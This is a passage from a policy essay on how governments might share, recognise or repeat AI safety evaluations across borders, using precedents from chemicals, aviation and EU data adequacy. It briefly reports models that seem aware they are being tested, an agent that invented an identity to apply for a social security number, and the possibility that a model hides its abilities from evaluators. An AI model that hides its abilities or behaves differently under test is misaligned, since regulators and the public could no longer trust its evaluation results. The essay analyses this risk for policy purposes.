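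NAAIMES turned some of these lessons into shared guidance. Under it, evaluators should report uncertainty, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the host, the version of the test code and every setting, which would let country B find out why its result differs from A's. The guidance draws heavily on a draft from the American standards agency NIST, so American evaluators should find it easy to follow. But it covers only automatically graded tests that someone else has already built, and these are mostly tests of ability. It excludes tests of safeguards, most issues specific to agents, studies of how much a model helps people do a task, and the interpretation of results. If A's evaluator gives the model written tasks and B's evaluator has biologists work with the model for two weeks, the guidance covers only A's method.

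### When evaluators agree on a wrong result

Two evaluators who run the same faulty test will get matching but misleading scores, just as countries that use the same OECD test guideline will all miss whatever it fails to detect. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI built it by having engineers filter an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

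OpenAI had examined 138 problems that one of its models failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the full benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function name that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI also tested models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which meant the models had seen those problems in training. Tests that reject correct solutions make models look weaker than they are, while exposure in training makes them look stronger, so nobody can correct a score without checking the individual tasks.

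OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but later audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best model had scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests checked too little. A safety regulator that had written either benchmark into law would have needed to replace it within a few years.

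Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In the third joint exercise, one task asked an agent to invent an identity and apply for a social security number. The agent did so, then called the task a simulation that people should use responsibly. In the English tasks alone, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in which one agent seemed aware of the simulation and five in which the other did. They attribute much of this awareness to the design of the simulated tools, though not in the identity task.

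NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any such remarks with the results, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. Realistic tasks reduce the risk, but no shared protocol can yet show that a model that behaved well in A's test would behave the same way with the public. B therefore has strong reason to be cautious about accepting a reassuring result, even if its own evaluator has obtained the same one.

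### Access to unreleased models

Six of the seven main models in the joint exercises had open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The most capable commercial models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control, and before release the developer decides who may test them. The EU's AI Office can now test models itself, and American agencies get early access under their voluntary framework, but neither arrangement gives an evaluator in a third country the same version to test.

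The kind of access matters too, because an evaluator who can only send questions to a model may miss what one who can inspect its internal workings would find. Adan and colleagues compared African evaluation projects with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' access, computing power, time and freedom to reach their own conclusions. None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented all of these conditions, though few university projects anywhere would.

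Sharing logs is a partial substitute for access to the model. Canada and Kenya graded answers that Singapore's team had generated, so they could check the grading without running the models. Country B could do the same with A's logs. This would reveal lenient grading, but not whether A's evaluator had tried hard enough to draw out the dangerous ability.

### Dangerous test content

Evaluators can't simply publish a test of weapons knowledge for others to repeat, because it might teach readers something dangerous, and developers might train on the questions. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but hold back dangerous datasets and successful ways around a model's safeguards. A second evaluator would then know what kind of test the first had run, but not whether the questions were any good. OpenAI found faults in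 SWE-bench Verified because at least six engineers could read each problem it audited.

Governments could get around this through secure joint testing, in which cleared staff from both countries inspect and run the secret tasks together. American drug inspectors similarly observed audits in Europe before relying on their counterparts. The three published exercises used mainly public benchmarks, so they offer little evidence of how well secure joint testing would work. Governments may have done such tests in secret, but other countries cannot rely on results they have not seen.

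### Models that change after the test

A firewall's security certificate goes out of date when the maker patches the software. The firm responsible for an AI product may not even control the updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications rely on another company's model, which can change without notice. A bank could therefore hold a valid certificate for a system whose main component the supplier replaced last week.

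Lee and colleagues propose keeping a safety case up to date instead. A safety case uses claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the weapons test, the claim might be that the model cannot give serious help, the evidence would be its score on the 200 tasks, and the reasoning would explain why those tasks cover what a weapon-maker needs. If the model changes, the developer has to replace the evidence and check that the reasoning still holds. A government body or accredited firm would review the case, and a registry would keep each version, so B could see which model had been tested by A's evaluator. Their case study covers a government system for assessing tenders, a much easier subject than a frontier model whose developer is still discovering its abilities.

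A simpler idea is a standard machine-readable report that accompanies the system across borders. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the lists of software components that the American government made a condition of its purchases. The report would mainly cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so it would help a foreign buyer more than an authority worried about weapons.

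Evaluators could also rerun a few tasks after each update. NAAIMES already suggests comparing results from a small sample with published scores before a full test, to catch a badly hosted copy of a model. If the scores rose or fell sharply, B would know that A's result no longer applied, but a handful of tasks could easily miss a new dangerous ability.

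## Common AI rules or mutual recognition

A shared test method would let country B understand country A's test result, but the two governments would still have to decide what B must do with it. Some proposals would bind every state to the same safety rules, others would have states accept each other's certificates, and several combine the two.

### The case for common rules

Unlike a badly tested kettle, a badly tested AI model can hurt people in countries that never admitted it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people can use many models over the internet, that thieves can copy a model's digital files, and that someone could release an AI-designed germ far from where they designed it. If country A wrongly clears a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, country B can ban the model and still suffer the attack.

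Mutual recognition could worsen regulatory arbitrage. If twenty countries accept each other's approvals, a developer needs only one and has reason to choose the authority with the weakest requirements. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, compares such developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Governments that want to attract AI companies may then compete by weakening their rules. Marwala names no developer that has moved for this reason, so the size of the problem is unclear, but the EU's notified bodies have the same weakness.

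Laboratory evidence also suggests that competition erodes caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to the opponent's last move. Their general taste for risk alone did not explain the pattern. A game is a weak guide to how governments or companies behave, but it illustrates why a safety rule that binds only one of two rivals may not last.

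Common rules can also win industry support, because firms under strict rules at home often want their foreign competitors to face the same rules. Trager and colleagues cite the belief that this was one reason American companies supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer.

### A framework treaty with later protocols

States that disagree on a subject usually start with a framework convention, which sets general duties and creates a regular conference of members to negotiate the details in later treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose one for AI that would be open to all states. Its general duties would be minimums that governments could exceed. Members could wait for better evidence before fixing details that would be hard to amend.

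Villalobos and Maas fear that without such a treaty, two rival ones will emerge. The United States and its allies might sign one on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might bring the countries that felt excluded into another that put more weight on sharing AI's benefits.

The main drawback is delay. The climate convention took effect in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect ten and twenty-one years after it did. The ozone treaties were much faster, with the Montreal Protocol taking effect four months after the convention. Governments may also treat the floor as all they need to do.

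Villalobos and Maas would therefore put binding duties into the original treaty wherever states already agree, perhaps including a ban on some kinds of highly advanced AI system. The treaty would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and could make access to members' markets depend on compliance. These changes would make the treaty more useful but harder to join, because a government that can accept a vague duty to reduce risks may refuse a ban.

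The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that international coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves less room for regulatory experiments. Losing that room is a serious drawback for AI, because evaluators are still finding out which tests work. If a treaty required every country to use the same test, no country would be using a different one that might expose its faults.

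### The case for mutual recognition

Marwala considers a single global regulator unlikely because governments see AI as a matter of national power. He proposes that countries recognise each other's certificates if these are based on standards that a body such as ISO has developed with broad participation. Developers would have "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model. Countries could begin with a few core safety standards and continue to differ on issues such as privacy and political speech.

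Mutual recognition also reduces repeated assessments. Wasi and colleagues note that the same system may count as low-risk in one country and high-risk in another, so its maker goes through several assessments, which burden small firms most. They would let each country decide by law what is acceptable and use common technical standards to show whether a system meets those requirements. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report that firms do not know which of the many frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Google's charitable arm paid for that work, and Google would gain from fewer duplicate checks, but a small company would gain more in proportion to its size.

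Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that security certification helped firms comply with EU data protection law partly because security controls are fairly stable, whereas a certified model may behave differently on new inputs. They also acknowledge that large companies can shape standards to suit themselves and price out smaller ones.

These arguments fit ordinary AI products best. If a recruitment program from country A turns out to be biased, it mostly harms applicants in the countries that admitted it, and each of those countries can take it off its market. The case for common rules concerns a much smaller group of models, whose harm would reach countries that had refused them.

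### Sharing data or a minimum standard

Under the OECD's chemicals system, governments accept each other's test data and draw their own conclusions. The same design for AI would spare developers a second test and leave each government answerable to its own public for its decision. But it would not protect one country from a model released in another if the harm crossed the border.

Recognizing foreign rules only if they meet a common minimum offers some protection against that. Aviation works this way. China's civil aviation law accepts foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them at least match the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results, but it issues no licences itself. A common minimum also takes less work than comparing countries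 in pairs, since twenty countries require only twenty comparisons instead of 190.

A minimum standard is useful only if it is demanding enough. The United States exceeded ICAO's standards when it approved the 737 MAX, so enforcing them could not have caught the error in that approval. AI has no agreed minimum yet for dangerous capabilities.

### Equivalence decisions and the courts

A government can also recognise foreign rules on its own, without a treaty. EU law lets firms send personal data abroad without extra safeguards if the European Commission finds that the destination protects it adequately. The foreign law need not copy the EU's. According to *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026), protection must be "essentially equivalent", and a finding can cover a whole country, a territory, a sector or an international organisation.

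The Commission approved a first arrangement with the United States, Safe Harbour, in 2000. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 after a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the court annulled that too in July 2020 (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). The judges objected that American intelligence agencies could collect more data than was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective remedy.

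The Commission adopted a third decision in July 2023, after the United States had limited surveillance and created a body to hear complaints. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), but the judges assessed American law as it stood in 2023. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' promises under the arrangement. Schrems's organisation noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transfers. The officials who run the arrangement on both sides said in November that it was safe (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*), but they would be expected to defend it, and only a court can settle the question.

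An AI equivalence decision would face similar problems. The court considered what the intelligence agencies could do with the data as well as how companies handled it. A court reviewing an AI decision might likewise ask whether a foreign government could order its evaluators to clear a favoured company's model. The Commission would have little evidence to give the judges about the American framework for frontier models, because that framework is unpublished.

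Recognition can also take too long to withdraw. Safe Harbour lasted fifteen years and Privacy Shield four before the EU Court of Justice struck them down, but a dangerous model could cause harm within weeks. An equivalence decision on AI would therefore need an authority that can suspend it immediately, without waiting for a judgment.

### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving national regulators to deal with companies. States would first agree on minimum standards. The organisation would then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and judges both whether a country has the right laws and whether its system achieves eleven practical outcomes.

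Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Similarly, American aviation law lets the United States bar a country's airlines if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. Certification could also require each state to enforce the ban, so a government that ignored it would risk its own access to other certified states' markets.

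Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would limit the sanction to chips. States could import the most advanced chips only if they had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. Enforcement is plausible because many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies worldwide. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could build dangerous models with fewer chips or spread training over many sites.

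There is a strong case for making market access conditional on AI safety standards, because governments notice the benefit of access to large markets, as they do the export-credit discount for states that protect aircraft lenders. But customs officers can't easily tell whether a foreign model wrote the software in a washing machine, whereas they can identify an aircraft. The threat of exclusion is also weak against a country that already cannot buy the best chips or has learned to make its own, much as it was against Russia over leased aircraft.

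### What a second test is worth

Under all these designs, B can lose protection by relying on A's evaluator instead of also using its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a dangerous ability that each country's evaluator would miss 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both would miss it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If B relies on A's evaluator alone, the ability would be missed 20 per cent of the time, five times as often.

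The 4 per cent figure assumes that a failed test in either country keeps the model out of both. If a developer could fail A's test and take the model to B without disclosing the result, B would have only its own evaluator and the figure would return to 20 per cent. B would have paid for a test and be no safer than if it had relied on A's. Testing twice therefore has no benefit without a duty to report evaluations failed abroad.

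Evaluators' errors are also unlikely to be independent. Both may use the same faulty tasks, or the model may recognise both tests and hide what it can do. If each evaluator misses 20 per cent of the time and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The second test therefore reduces the risk by 16 percentage points if the correlation is zero, 8 points if it is 0.5 and 1.6 points if it is 0.9. The government institutes' joint exercises did not measure this correlation.

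Suppose further that one model in twenty has a dangerous ability and that the second test costs $1 million.

| Correlation between misses | Both evaluators miss | Cost of the second test per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $125 million |
| 0.5 | 12% | $250 million |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | $1.25 billion |

Spending $250 million could be worthwhile for a model that might help kill thousands of people, although not every missed ability leads to a disaster. That would be far too much for a recruitment program whose victims can complain and get a new decision.

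The case for a second test does not extend to twenty. A third independent evaluator would reduce the risk only from 4 to 0.8 per cent, at $625 million per miss avoided. Each added test would also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe models, twenty independent tests would have about a 64 per cent chance of flagging a safe model at least once. Two or three evaluators using different methods would give most of the protection at much lower cost.

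### A design for each layer

The record of private-law harmonization suggests that the choice between common AI rules and mutual recognition of results should vary by layer, from definitions to release.

| Layer | Design the record favours | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | One common text, open to every state | The apostille's standard form |
| Test method | A common core that evaluators can add to | OECD test guidelines |
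| Test data | Mutual acceptance, with a right to spot checks | Chemical safety data |
| Accreditation of testers | Managed mutual recognition | Security certificates, drug-factory inspections |
| Risk threshold | A common floor for harm that crosses borders, national limits otherwise | ICAO's minimum standards |
| Release decision | Each state for itself | The 737 MAX groundings |

A common vocabulary could be useful even though the bodies able to write it are slow, because what counts as an "attempt", or as testing with safeguards off, changes much less often than the models do. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that ISO and IEC usually revise a standard only every five years and sell most of their texts. Government institutes could publish the definitions free of charge.

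A common test method makes evaluators more likely to make the same errors, which is the problem in the calculation above. But Lee and colleagues warn that without a common method, safety evidence is hard to verify or reproduce. The common core should therefore be small enough to leave evaluators time for their own methods, and B's evaluator should use that time to try something A's evaluator did not.

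Accepting foreign test data is risky because no government inspects AI evaluators as thoroughly as it inspects chemical laboratories. The receiving government cannot easily tell whether a low score on a test for dangerous abilities means the model is safe or the test was poor. It can reduce this risk by treating good and bad results differently. If a test brings out a dangerous ability, the model has that ability, and the government can check the logs. A test that finds nothing proves much less, so the government should accept a reassuring result only provisionally and rerun part of the test when the stakes are high.

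Accreditation may lead buyers and officials to take a certificate to mean more than it does. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which software that reads emotions from faces was assessed using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, but the assessment did not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act. Accreditation should therefore cover a named kind of test, and foreign evaluators should watch the applicant run it, as members of the security-certificate arrangement do before admitting a new issuer.

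Negotiating a common minimum standard for AI risk could take longer than a generation of models lasts. The paper on safety institutes suggests that like-minded governments set risk thresholds first, and it names the eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, including the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea. That would leave out China, but the signatories would benefit immediately because the standard would apply to the models their own companies build. The standard could first cover models' ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction, where governments disagree least, while limits on matters such as bias stay national.

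National control over release has two weaknesses. The first is that a government can delay a foreign model to protect its own companies, as President Trump accused Canada of doing with business jets. AI agreements could limit such abuse by copying the EU's rules for goods, which put the burden of proof on the authority. The second, which is harder to fix, is that B's refusal achieves very little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model. For models above the floor, a common ban on publishing the weights would protect B as no form of recognition can.

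### The United States and China

Such a ban would need both the United States and China, which distrust each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between them would take time and money from safety research and make it much harder to cooperate on the research that remained. Officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. Each government would also have reason to suspect the other's evaluators of being lenient with their own country's companies.

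Inspection could reduce that suspicion, but it would also raise fears of spying. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and AI companies would fear losing their own secrets in the same way. Much of the relevant testing is also secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often regulate AI there through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. For now, neither the United States nor China could sensibly rely on the other's assurance that a model is no use for hacking or weapons.

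They could still agree on things that require less trust. The paper on safety institutes recommends common standards with China for processes such as incident response. Qiao and colleagues, in a project with leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, want governments to produce evaluation evidence that others can compare and review, and to coordinate their incident reporting. Either government could check a warning from the other before acting on it, and would lose little if it proved false.

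Chinese and American courts enforce foreign arbitral awards, and China accepts foreign aircraft certificates that meet ICAO's minimum standard. In both cases, acceptance depends partly on something the other government doesn't control, either arbitrators the parties chose or a standard that a United Nations agency audits. China also kept the power to reverse its acceptance, and used it to ground the 737 MAX.
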